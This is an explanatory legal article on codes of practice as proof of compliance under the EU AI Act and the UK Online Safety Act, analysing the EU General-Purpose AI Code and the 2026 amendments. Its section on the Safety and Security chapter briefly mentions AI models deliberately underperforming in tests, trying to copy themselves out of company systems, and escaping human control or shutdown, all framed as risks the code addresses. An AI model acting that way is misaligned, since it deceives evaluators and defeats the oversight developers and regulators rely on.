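# Codes of practice as proof of legal compliance for AI developers in the EU and the UK

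## What is an endorsed code of practice, and what kinds of legal protection can it give?

A code of practice sets out practical steps for meeting a duty. Trade bodies, companies and governments all write them, and most have no legal force. An endorsed code is one that a regulator has issued, or formally assessed as adequate, for showing compliance with a particular law. Following an endorsed code gives a company some assurance that the regulator or a court will accept that the company has met its duty. How much assurance it gives depends on the statute behind the code.

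Two sets of endorsed codes now affect AI developers in Europe. The EU has the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, drawn up under the AI Act of 2024. In the UK, the communications regulator Ofcom writes codes for online services under the Online Safety Act 2023.

### Why the law states the duty and a code supplies the detail

Both statutes state their main duties in very general terms. Article 55 of the AI Act requires companies with the most powerful models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" and to give those models "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". The Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services to take "proportionate measures" against illegal content. These phrases do not specify which tests an engineer should run, or how many.

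Legislatures mostly leave these duties general on purpose. They are slow, and a technical requirement fixed in a statute can be out of date before the statute takes effect. The same duty also has to fit companies with very different sizes and products, and a duty that describes a result leaves each company free to find the cheapest good way of reaching it. The drawback is that nobody knows in advance how much a company has to do to comply. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) argue in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that if nothing settles this, every provider has to invent its own proof that its methods are adequate, and every assessor has to judge evidence that is hard to compare across cases. They are writing about technical standards, but the argument applies equally well to codes.

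British workplace safety law has followed this pattern for half a century. The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* relies on a few broad duties. Section 3, for instance, requires every employer to run the business so that people outside its workforce are not exposed to risks to their health and safety, "so far as reasonably practicable". Section 1(2) sets out Parliament's aim that regulations and approved codes would, over time, replace older, more specific statutes.

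The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator, now has the power to approve codes. Under section 16 it must consult other bodies and obtain a minister's consent. It may approve all or part of a code, including one written by someone else, and must publish a notice naming the legal provisions that the code covers. It can revise or withdraw a code through much the same process, without a new Act of Parliament. In a consultation paper quoted by the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL), HSE explained that codes clarify what words such as "suitable", "sufficient" and "adequate" require, and that it has mainly used them for high-risk activities where some precision is needed. The two AI-related laws rely on similar words.

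### Codes compared with approval of each product

A legislature can instead require each company to get permission before it acts. Section 15(4) of the 1974 Act lets ministers do this through regulations that make a requirement depend on HSE's approval. Under EU product law, an independent assessor, called a notified body, must examine certain products before the manufacturer may sell them. Some AI systems are subject to this kind of rule. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, makes the European Commission, the EU's executive, responsible for the pre-market check where the Commission's AI Office supervises the system.

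Article 55 contains no such approval step for general-purpose models. The provider decides what the duty requires, releases the model, and answers for that decision later if the regulator disagrees. In practice, the two arrangements probably differ most when the regulator is slow or understaffed, because delay keeps a product off the market if the company needs approval but leaves it on sale if the company relies on a code. A code also lets the regulator examine a general method once instead of every company's plan, which saves both sides a great deal of work but means that the regulator may learn of a bad plan only after release.

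### Five legal effects, from weakest to strongest

Laws differ in how much weight they give codes of practice. A useful way to compare these laws is by who bears the burden of proof when a company and a regulator disagree. The side with that burden must convince whoever decides the dispute, and loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

Ordinary guidance, such as HSE's leaflets, books and web pages, gives the least legal protection. *Legal status of HSE guidance and ACOPs* (HSE, 2024) tells employers that they need not follow guidance but that those who do "will normally be doing enough to comply with the law". An employer can therefore follow the guidance and still be in breach. A court may consider the guidance, but the burden of proof stays where the underlying law puts it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes its guidelines on general-purpose AI models as non-binding, because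 only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. It adds that the Commission will still base its enforcement on them, so a company that ignores them can expect to have to defend its approach.

A code has more weight when the legislation itself names it as a way to demonstrate compliance. Codes of conduct under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, have this status. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, a March 2025 article on AI-Regulation.com, calls them the closest precedent for the EU's AI code. Following such a code is evidence of compliance. The company still has to make its case, but it can rely mainly on its record of following the code. The authority must take that record seriously, but it can consider the other facts and find that the company did not comply, without first having to rebut a presumption of compliance.

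A rebuttable presumption requires the decision-maker to accept that the company complied until somebody proves otherwise. The usual European example is the harmonised standard, a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the European Commission's request. If a manufacturer builds a machine to such a standard, the machine is presumed to meet the safety requirements that the standard covers. In EU law this is called the presumption of conformity, and according to the Commission it puts the burden on public authorities "to disprove conformity".

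Standards gain that effect through a fairly laborious process. The Commission's request identifies the legal provisions that need support. Committees of national delegations at the standards bodies (for AI, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC) then draft the text, with an annex that maps its clauses to those provisions. Independent consultants check the mapping, and the national standards bodies vote. The Commission then decides whether to cite the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Bisconti and Galisai point out that the legal effect comes from this citation, not from the standard itself. They also note that the duty to comply remains, so an authority can still act against a dangerous machine, but it must produce good evidence of the danger.

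Approved codes under the 1974 Act also create a presumption, but against companies that depart from the code. For example, a factory might install a light sensor on a press when the code recommends a fixed guard. Under section 17, departing from the code is not in itself an offence. But if HSE prosecutes the factory for breaching the guarding rules and proves that it departed from the relevant part of the code, the court must treat that point as proved against the factory unless it is satisfied that the sensor met the legal requirement in another way. Section 17 has no matching presumption in favour of a factory that fitted the guard. HSE gives that assurance instead, telling employers who follow an approved code that they "will be doing enough" on the specific matters it covers, this time without the word "normally".

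Deemed compliance gives stronger protection than a presumption, because the regulator cannot rebut it by showing that the steps were inadequate. Under the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, for example, a website operator that follows industry guidelines approved by the Federal Trade Commission counts as complying with the Commission's privacy rules for children. The operator must be able to show that it followed the guidelines, which leaves plenty of room for dispute. If the Commission comes to think the guidelines are too weak, however, it can change them or withdraw its approval, but it cannot treat the operator as having broken the law by relying on them.

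Individual approval gives the strongest protection, although strictly it is an alternative to a code and not an effect of following one. A company that wants to sell a new medicine must first persuade the medicines regulator, with trial data, that the product is safe and effective enough. Once the company has authorisation, the regulator needs grounds to withdraw it. The protection is strong because an official has examined that particular product, and for the same reason it does not extend to the company's next product.

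Without individual approval, a company is protected only on matters the code or standard covers. Article 40 of the AI Act grants the presumption of conformity only "to the extent that those standards cover" the legal requirements, and HSE's promise has the same limit. A company can follow a code perfectly and still have no legal protection for a risk the code omits, which is a serious limitation in a field where new risks appear every few months.

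### The trouble with "safe harbour"

People often call all of these protections, apart from individual approval, a "safe harbour". The phrase covers any rule that shields a company from some legal consequence if it follows stated steps, whatever the consequence and however firm the protection. The American children's privacy statute puts its deemed-compliance rule under the heading "Safe harbors". *The AI Act's GPAI Code* instead uses the term for a proposal to spare companies from punitive enforcement if they had tried in good faith to keep their commitments under the EU code.

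More precise terms are used too loosely as well. The same article said that signatories, the companies that sign the EU code, could use their adherence as a "presumption of conformity". The EU legislature has since rejected that reading. It wrote in recital 41, part of the explanatory preamble to the July 2026 amendments, that the AI Act's codes have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The UK Parliament chose a much stronger rule, under which a company that takes the measures in Ofcom's codes "is to be treated as complying" with the duty concerned. Following the EU code is therefore evidence of compliance, while following the UK codes is deemed compliance. Calling both a safe harbour hides this difference, which a company's lawyers need to know.

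### The two laws

The Online Safety Act regulates online services, not AI models as such. It covers "user-to-user" services, where people can encounter content that other users have generated, uploaded or shared, as well as search services and services that publish pornography. It applies to a foreign company if its service has a significant number of UK users, targets the UK market, or can be used in the UK and poses a material risk of significant harm to people there. Providers of user-to-user and search services must carry out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risks from illegal content and then take proportionate measures to reduce them. These measures can cover algorithm design, content moderation and staff policies. If children are likely to use a service, its provider must also protect them from content that is harmful but legal. Ofcom writes the codes and enforces the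 Act. Providers had three months from the publication of Ofcom's risk-assessment guidance to complete their first assessments. Ofcom published the guidance on illegal content in December 2024, the duties to act on those risks took effect in March 2025, and the main child-safety duties took effect in July 2025.

The AI Act, by contrast, regulates models directly. Part of it covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into many products. It places duties on the provider, the company that puts the model on the EU market. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for legal scholars, all such providers must prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Some exceptions apply to open-source models.

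Providers of systemic-risk models, those with the most advanced capabilities, have heavier duties. Under *Article 51*, a model is presumed to be in this group if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps), and the Commission can also designate models below that line. Providers must test these models, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The Commission alone supervises these rules, through the AI Office. The rules have applied since 2 August 2025, but SCL, the UK's Society for Computers and Law, noted in *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) that the AI Office could enforce them only from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones.

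Article 55 gives providers of systemic-risk models three ways to show that they comply. They can rely on an endorsed code until a harmonised standard is published, follow the standard once there is one, or demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Only the standard would bring a presumption of conformity, but the standards European bodies are now drafting cover high-risk AI systems, such as those in regulated products, rather than general-purpose models. In practice, developers of frontier models can currently either rely on the code or make their own case to the Commission.

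## What does a developer promise by signing the EU code?

A developer that chooses to rely on the EU code first sends the AI Office a form signed by someone with authority to bind the company. The European Commission treats the signature as a signal of "intent to adhere" and plans to focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the code. A company can leave out a chapter, but the Commission warns that the company then cannot use the code to help prove compliance on that subject. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties, according to the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

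The code's objectives include a warning that adhering to the code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*).

### Who wrote the code

Article 56 of the AI Act makes the AI Office responsible for encouraging codes of practice but contains few rules on how to draft one. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024), the Office appointed independent experts to chair and vice-chair four working groups and write the text. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the others covered risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) reports 13 drafters and over 1,000 contributors, including model developers,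 academics, rightsholders and civil society groups.

Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulatory changes, dates the three drafts to 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. Between drafts, the chairs gathered comments through a survey, working-group meetings and, according to the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), workshops for model providers. The chairs missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025, and the final text came out on 10 July, three weeks before the duties it covers took effect.

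The code still needed an adequacy assessment, the published finding that it covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The Commission concluded in its opinion of 1 August 2025, C(2025) 5361, that the code "adequately covers" them. The AI Board, which represents the member states, separately found the code adequate.

Article 56 calls for key performance indicators "as appropriate", meaning measurable signs of whether a code is achieving its aims. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) offered some examples, but the Commission noted that the final code has no formal indicators. According to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, the Commission considered the reporting commitments good enough for now. BABL AI's *EU Commission Confirms General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as Adequate Tool* adds that it encouraged later versions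 to explore performance metrics. Meanwhile, a signatory has to argue that its safeguards are sufficient without an agreed figure for, say, the share of attacks they should stop. The lack of figures also makes it harder to tell whether the code is reducing risk or mainly generating paperwork.

### The complaint about legitimacy

Filling in the details of the Act's general duties means making policy. Critics object that unelected experts did this work after long discussions with the companies concerned.

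The list of risks is probably the best example. Torchio and Goodger (2025) traced how it changed between drafts in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief for the European Policy Centre think tank. The first draft named six systemic risks. The second kept some, such as nuclear risks, in a main group and moved others, including risks to fundamental rights, into a group of "additional risks for consideration". Critics said this made large-scale discrimination an optional concern and had no basis in the Act. Torchio and Goodger also cite a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which found that industry had privileged access to Commission meetings and dedicated workshops. Experts in the working groups reported a marked loss of transparency from around the third draft.

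Defenders of the process can point out that, according to the third draft, the AI Office selected the chairs for their expertise and independence, including having no financial interests in the matter. The European Commission's timeline shows that the AI Board received a briefing and the European Parliament invited the chairs, both in December 2024. Companies also lost some arguments, since the final text kept external testing of models. Despite their criticism, Torchio and Goodger concluded that the Commission had mostly managed an inclusive process well.

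These points largely answer the charge that industry wrote its own rules. They are a weaker answer to the objection that elected politicians should decide which risks matter most, because Parliament heard from the drafters but never voted on their list. Public authorities did at least make the final decision, since the Commission and the Board could have rejected the code, and the Commission could then have written common rules itself.

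### The Transparency and Copyright chapters

Two short chapters are open to every provider of a general-purpose model. The first, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani), sets out three measures. A signatory promises to keep documentation of its model up to date, to give relevant parts to companies that build on the model and, on request, to the AI Office, and to protect the quality and security of the records. The chapter comes with a standard form for the documentation. These measures do not apply to qualifying open-source models unless the models pose systemic risk.

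The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) describes five measures in the Copyright chapter. A signatory adopts a copyright policy and, when it crawls the web for training data, must respect rightsholders' notices reserving their rights. It also takes technical steps to prevent infringing outputs, forbids infringing uses in its terms and conditions, and names a contact for complaints. Torchio and Goodger object that the rules on data collection cover only web crawling, although developers also get data from their own users and from connected devices. The chapter helps a company show that it has a proper copyright policy, but it does not change copyright law, so a signatory can follow every measure and still infringe someone's rights.

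### Writing a safety framework

The Safety and Security chapter is much longer and applies only to systemic-risk models. It sets out ten commitments (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

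The first commitment is to write a safety framework, which explains how the developer assesses and limits severe risks from all its models. The framework must state the developer's risk levels, the safeguards each level would require, and how the developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. It must also state when the developer expects to build a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached so far. If governments or other outsiders influence whether a model goes ahead, the framework must describe how.

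Developers must do some testing while the model is still in training. In the framework, the company sets its own "trigger points", such as an amount of computing power used or a stage of development, at which it runs lighter evaluations. It must do a full assessment before placing the model on the EU market.

The developer must review its framework at least once a year, checking whether it is still adequate and whether staff have followed it. It must also record any departures from the framework and the reasons for them. Leading companies had already adopted some such practices voluntarily, and *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares them with the code's third draft.

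### Identifying and analysing the risks

Samwald and colleagues name four risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

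The developer must also look for other systemic risks in five broad areas, namely public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The chapter's examples include discrimination, damage to mental health and child sexual abuse material. Torchio and Goodger welcomed the end of the two-tier list, but some of the difference between the tiers remains. A signatory cannot drop cyberattacks from its assessment, whereas it can drop discrimination if it examines the risk from its model and concludes that it is not systemic.

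For each risk it identifies, the developer writes scenarios of how harm could happen, gathers outside information, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. The developer can give the estimate as a number or a word such as "moderate". It also chooses the tests, which could include question sets, simulated tasks, attacks by specialist testers, or studies of how much the model helps a person do something dangerous.

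The rules on testing quality are stricter. Evaluations must be "at least state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as going beyond the best practice accepted among developers. Testers must bring out the model's full abilities, using at least the skill and tools a relevant attacker would have, and guard against the model deliberately underperforming. They also need enough time, and the chapter gives 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations.

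Qualified outside evaluators must test the model as well. A developer can go without them if it searched early and found nobody suitable, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. It can also skip outside testing for a risk on which the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, typically an older one that has already been through the full process. Models released before the chapter's publication can serve as references without having been through that process. This exception probably matters little for new frontier models, because a model qualifies to skip outside testing only if its benchmark scores are at most marginally higher than the reference model's.

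### Deciding whether to go ahead

After analysing the risks, the developer decides whether they are acceptable. The code requires measurable risk tiers for each of the four named risks, defined at least partly by what the model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The developer explains how it uses the tiers. It also adds a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and safeguards can fail. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it may not proceed until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment. This may mean delaying a release or withdrawing a model already on the market.

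The chapter does not specify where to set the tiers or how much risk is too much. One developer might set its critical tier for biology at a model that helps a novice make a known pathogen, while another sets it at a model that helps an expert design a new one. Both tiers are measurable, and both companies could write a serious justification, but they might still reach opposite decisions about very similar models.

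*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds that this freedom causes problems in practice. Providers have "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate and report biological risks, and their results are hard to compare because methods, baselines and formats differ. Evaluations also tend to focus on ordinary public release and cover trusted-access programmes less consistently, though these can change a model's risk considerably.

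Martino Lena (2026) argues more broadly, in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, that developers take positions on what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, yet nobody makes them disclose these as decisions. This seems too strong for signatories, who must explain to the AI Office why they went ahead and keep a record of key decisions for it to inspect. But the code does not require them to present those decisions in a common form, and the public classification that Martino Lena proposes would make them easier to compare.

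### Safety and security measures

The developer chooses its own safety measures, but they must suit the risk and withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. Samwald and colleagues give examples such as filtering training data, monitoring what users ask, training the model to refuse certain requests, and giving access to vetted users first.

The code is more specific about security against theft, sabotage and unauthorised access. The developer has to name the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include insiders and an outside group roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Insiders include AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems. Hostile governments are not on the minimum list, but a developer that expects them to attack has to plan for them. An appendix lists protections, including strong encryption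 of stored model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), background checks and restricted access to data centres. A developer can replace a listed protection with another that achieves the same objective. The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

### The model report

Before release, the developer writes a model report for the AI Office. The report describes the model and the results of the risk assessment, explains in detail why the developer considers the risks acceptable, and states what would invalidate that explanation. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can see some of what the model did (Samwald et al.). The developer adds any available reports from outside evaluators and an outline of how it plans to develop the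 model over the next six months.

The AI Office receives these documents but does not approve them before release. A "confirmed" framework, as the chapter uses the term, is one that has passed the company's internal approvals. The company has to confirm its framework at least two weeks before release and give the Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it, so officials should have it for about a week before release. The model report, which contains the case for releasing the model, can arrive on release day. The full report can come up to 15 business days later if the Office accepts that the company is acting in good faith and the company sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding.

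Torchio and Goodger consider this dangerous because regulators may learn of a new capability too late, and they want developers to share interim reports before release. The final code does have safeguards during development, although they complain that it has none. The trigger-point tests apply in that period, and a signatory may continue developing a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. But the code gives the Office no right to see the full report in time to prevent the release.

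Signatories need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove commercially sensitive information from these summaries.

### Responsibility and serious incidents

Signatories must also decide who inside the company answers for these risks. Samwald and colleagues divide the work into overseeing risk management, managing the risks themselves, supporting and monitoring that work, and independently checking that it is adequate. A company can arrange this in its own way, but if it follows a model structure, it is presumed under the code to have fulfilled this measure. In that structure, a board committee oversees the risks, and the executive who monitors them is not also in charge of research or products. Companies must also give the people responsible enough staff, money and computing power. The European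 Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a checklist for putting the measure into practice.

After release, the developer watches for serious incidents and reports them to the AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities. The initial report covers what happened, who suffered harm and how the model was involved. Updates follow at least every four weeks until the company has resolved the matter, with a final report within 60 days after that. These are the chapter's main deadlines:

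| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Confirm the safety framework | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission that the model meets the systemic-risk conditions, and at least two weeks before release |
| Give the AI Office the framework | Within five business days of confirmation |
| Give the AI Office the model report | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| Update the report on a company's most capable models | At least every six months, with some exceptions |
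| Report serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Two days after learning of the model's involvement |
| Report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | Five days |
| Report a death | Ten days |
| Report serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

A near miss, where a serious incident could have happened but did not, has no specific reporting deadline, though it may require the developer to update its model report. The limits of the reporting duty are already debated. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

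### What the drafters cut

Between the third draft and the final text, the drafters removed whistleblower protection, the contested risk list and what Torchio and Goodger call "adequacy assessments for providers". Parts of all three remain in weaker or different forms. The four compulsory risks replaced the old list, and companies must still review the adequacy of their own frameworks.

The loss of the whistleblower commitment is probably more serious. The final chapter mentions protection from retaliation only as one example of a healthy risk culture. A signatory therefore promises to promote such a culture, but does not separately promise not to retaliate against an employee who reports a danger to the authorities. Employees still have some protection under EU whistleblower law, as the chapter acknowledges. Torchio and Goodger want the commitment restored, arguing that its removal weakens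 oversight of developers.

### Interpretation and revision

Much of the code depends on words such as "appropriate" and "adequate", which companies could easily interpret differently. To keep interpretations consistent, signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. Membership is optional, but BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* reports that most signatories have joined. The taskforce gives them a regular place to discuss the code's meaning with the regulator, which is a practical advantage of signing.

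The Commission expects the AI Office to monitor the code and coordinate updates at least every two years, which puts the first update in 2027 at the latest. New technology, emerging risks or experience with enforcement could prompt an earlier update, and CADE notes that the Commission can also reassess whether the code is adequate. No revised version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The Commission's code page still had the July 2025 text in September, and the Commission's 28 October report on risk responsibility interprets the original measures.

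A signatory's obligations can still change before then. The code requires state-of-the-art evaluations and risk modelling, so methods that satisfied it in July 2025 may no longer do so, even though its wording is the same.

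## Does following the EU code create a presumption of compliance?

No. Following the code gives a developer a recognised way to prove that it complies with the AI Act, but the Commission does not have to presume compliance. The EU legislature confirmed this in July 2026. The original text already supported this reading, although some scholars and lawyers read it differently, with some reason.

### The wording of the Act

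Articles 53(4) and 55(2) of the Act let providers of general-purpose models demonstrate compliance through a code, a harmonised standard or alternative means. The two paragraphs use almost the same words, but Article 53(4) covers the duties of every provider, and Article 55(2) covers the additional duties for systemic-risk models. For now, a provider "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance, whereas following a standard "grants providers the presumption of conformity". The July 2026 amendments did not change either paragraph, as a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act shows (Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)).

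The legislature dealt with codes and standards in neighbouring sentences, but gave a presumption of compliance only to companies that follow a standard. This is unlikely to be an oversight. In Recital 117, the part of the original preamble that explains these rules, the legislature called codes a "central tool" for compliance and wrote that providers should be able to rely on them. It mentioned a presumption only for standards, and only if the AI Office first assesses the standard as suitable to cover the duties, a condition that Articles 53 and 55 do not contain.

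The sentence on alternative means is badly drafted. It applies to providers that do not adhere to an approved code "or do not comply with a European harmonised standard". Read literally, it would require even a company that follows the code to justify an alternative, because no standard for these models exists at present. That cannot be the intended meaning, because it would make the right to rely on the code worthless. In the same recital, the legislature explained, much more sensibly, that alternative means are for providers who have no code or standard available, or who "choose not to rely on those".

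The code's objectives warn that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. This rules out deemed compliance of the UK kind, but not a rebuttable presumption, which is not conclusive either. In 2025 a lawyer could therefore still have argued that following the code created a presumption that the Commission had to rebut, but the 2026 amendment makes that argument much harder.

### What changed in July 2026

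Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, mostly concerns high-risk AI systems. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). One of its smaller changes rewrote Article 56(6), which governs how a code receives official endorsement.

The 2024 version of the Act allowed two levels of endorsement. The AI Office and the AI Board assessed whether the code was adequate. The Commission could then approve the code through an implementing act, a binding measure on which a committee of member-state representatives votes, and so "give it a general validity within the Union". It was unclear from the Act what general validity would add. It might have made the code the only acceptable way to comply, or simply confirmed the code's status in every member state.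 The Commission seems never to have used this power for the general-purpose code.

The amendment removed that power and left only the assessment. Under the final text on EUR-Lex, the Commission, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board", must assess whether codes "cover the obligations provided for in Articles 53 and 55". It must also "regularly monitor and evaluate the achievement of their objectives" and "publish its assessment of the adequacy of the codes of practice". The Board now advises on the assessment instead of jointly making it, though the Commission would need good reasons to depart from its advice. Replacing "AI Office" with "Commission" matters less, because Article 3 already defines the Office as a function of the Commission.

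The legislature explained this change in recital 41, where it also denied that the codes grant a presumption. It saw no strict need for an implementing act to approve the codes because their legal effect is limited. This reasoning is sensible enough. Member states would have good reason to want a vote on a code if following it forced the Commission to presume compliance, but a lighter procedure is enough for a code that only supplies evidence.

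The same July 2026 regulation has a much stronger rule for cybersecurity. Under the new Article 42(3), high-risk AI systems that meet certain conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act "shall be deemed to comply" with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. Lawmakers did not include such a rule for the codes, though they were evidently able to write one when they wanted to.

A court would probably treat recital 41 as confirming the natural reading of Articles 53(4) and 55(2), because it agrees with them. Recitals are not binding, and the EU courts do not let them override the articles they introduce. A lawyer could also object that recital 41 explains a change to Article 56(6), and that the legislature of 2026 cannot settle what its predecessor meant by Articles 53(4) and 55(2) two years earlier. Both objections would carry more weight if the recital conflicted with those two articles.

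Recital 41 also covers the codes of practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content, which have their own legal basis in Article 50(7). According to *Watermarking* (2026), a paper on the technical side of marking, the Commission found the first of these codes adequate on 8 July 2026 and the Board followed a day later. The paper concludes that following that code is not conclusive evidence of compliance and does not create a presumption like the one attached to standards.

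The wording for the marking code is, if anything, more favourable to companies than the wording for the general-purpose code. Article 50(7) requires the Commission to assess whether adherence is "adequate to ensure compliance", while the assessment under Article 56(6) covers only whether a code covers the duties. If adherence to the marking code creates no presumption, it is hard to see how adherence to the general-purpose code could.

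### Two loose ends in the drafting

Recital 41 states that providers should be able to rely on adequate codes under "Article 53(4) and Article 54(2)", but the legislature almost certainly meant Article 55(2) rather than Article 54(2). Article 55(2) deals with codes, while Article 54(2) requires a provider from outside the EU to let its authorised representative, the person or company that deals with the authorities on its behalf, carry out its tasks. Osborne Clarke also attached its cross-reference to recital 41 to Article 54(2). The mistake should do little harm in law, because providers of systemic-risk models get their right to rely on a code from Article 55(2) itself, not from the recital.

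Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still require providers who do not adhere to "an approved code of practice" to show alternative means of compliance. Since July 2026, however, the Commission has had no power to approve a code for general-purpose AI. A very literal reader might conclude that no approved code exists, so even signatories must now justify their own methods.

The better reading is that an approved code now means one that the Commission has assessed as adequate. Recital 41 supports this, as it refers to reliance on "codes of practice assessed as adequate pursuant to Article 56(6)". The legislature also said that it aimed to remove unnecessary formalities, and taking away the benefit of signing a code would fit poorly with that aim. However, the legislature could easily have replaced the word "approved" and did not, which leaves some doubt for companies relying on this reading.

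### The argument for a presumption

Some writers have credited the code with a presumption anyway. The March 2025 article on AI-Regulation.com did so while the code was still being drafted. The law article *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) stated that compliance with the code "provides a presumption of conformity" with the matching requirements of the Act. It cited no authority for this, though for its next point, that providers remain free to comply in other ways, it cited the chapter on Article 56 by Zlatko Grigorov and Ludivine Stewart in the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law.

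That commentary aims to present the strongest arguments on each side wherever the Act is unclear. Christoph Winter, its general editor, said that many of the most important provisions on general-purpose AI models "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation" (Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026)). The commentary came out in April 2026, three months before the amendment.

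Timing does not fully explain the disagreement. *Boiling the Frog*, a May 2026 paper on safety tests for AI agents, described the code as an interim way to demonstrate compliance that does not create a legal presumption. Careful readers could reach that view without recital 41.

The best argument for a presumption of compliance starts from the duty to show alternative means, which applies only to companies that do not follow the code. They have to show that their means are adequate and submit them to the Commission for assessment. If companies that follow the code had to do the same, they would gain nothing by following it, so the Act must relieve them of some burden. The Commission has also found that the code covers the legal duties, so, the argument goes, a company that follows the code meets those duties, at least until someone shows otherwise.

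This shows that companies that follow the code are better off, but they can be better off without a presumption of compliance. They do not have to prove that their general method is suitable, which might otherwise take hundreds of pages for a systemic-risk model. They still have to show that they applied the method well. The Act allows them to rely on the code "to demonstrate compliance", and they would not need to demonstrate compliance if the Commission had to presume it.

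The code's adequacy also does not establish that a particular company complies with the Act. The code lets developers choose many of their own tests, risk tiers and safeguards, and the Commission could not assess those choices in August 2025 because nobody had made them yet. A company might carry out every step in the code and still pick weak tests. This could be seen as a breach of the code, which requires state-of-the-art evaluations, or as following the code without meeting the Act. Either way, the Commission's finding of adequacy does not establish whether those tests were good enough.

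A more modest version of the argument is compatible with recital 41, because the legislature rejected only a "presumption of conformity", a technical term from EU product law. Officials can still treat a company's full record of following an adequate code as ordinary evidence that it probably complies. They can decline to draw that inference, or abandon it when other facts make it unconvincing, which a real presumption would not allow.

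### What "rely on" can still mean

General EU administrative law gives the words "rely on" more force than they have alone. EU institutions must examine all the relevant facts of a case carefully and impartially, and must give reasons for their decisions. The Commission therefore could not ignore a company's record of following the code. If it found a breach, it would have to explain why following an adequate code was not enough, and a court could annul the decision if the explanation was missing or made no sense.

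A company might also invoke the principle of legitimate expectations, which in some circumstances lets someone hold an EU institution to a precise and unconditional assurance it has given them. The Commission officially stated in its 2025 opinion that the code adequately covers the duties, and signatories have presumably spent a good deal of money relying on that statement. But the opinion concerns the code in general, not any company's conduct. Given the warning in the code's objectives, a prudent company could hardly take the opinion as a promise that it would never face a challenge.

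How much this principle helps probably depends on how precise the relevant measure is. Suppose someone steals a model's weights. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code allows five days for such a theft. The developer reports on the fourth day, but the Commission tries to penalise it, arguing that the law required a report within 24 hours. The developer has a strong reply because it met a specific deadline in a code that the Commission had found adequate.

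Suppose the dispute is about whether the developer properly tested its model's ability to help with cyberattacks. The code does not prescribe a particular test, so the developer cannot point to any assurance that the tests it chose were adequate and has to defend them on their merits. The most important and expensive decisions under the code are mostly like this one, with the choice of method left to the developer.

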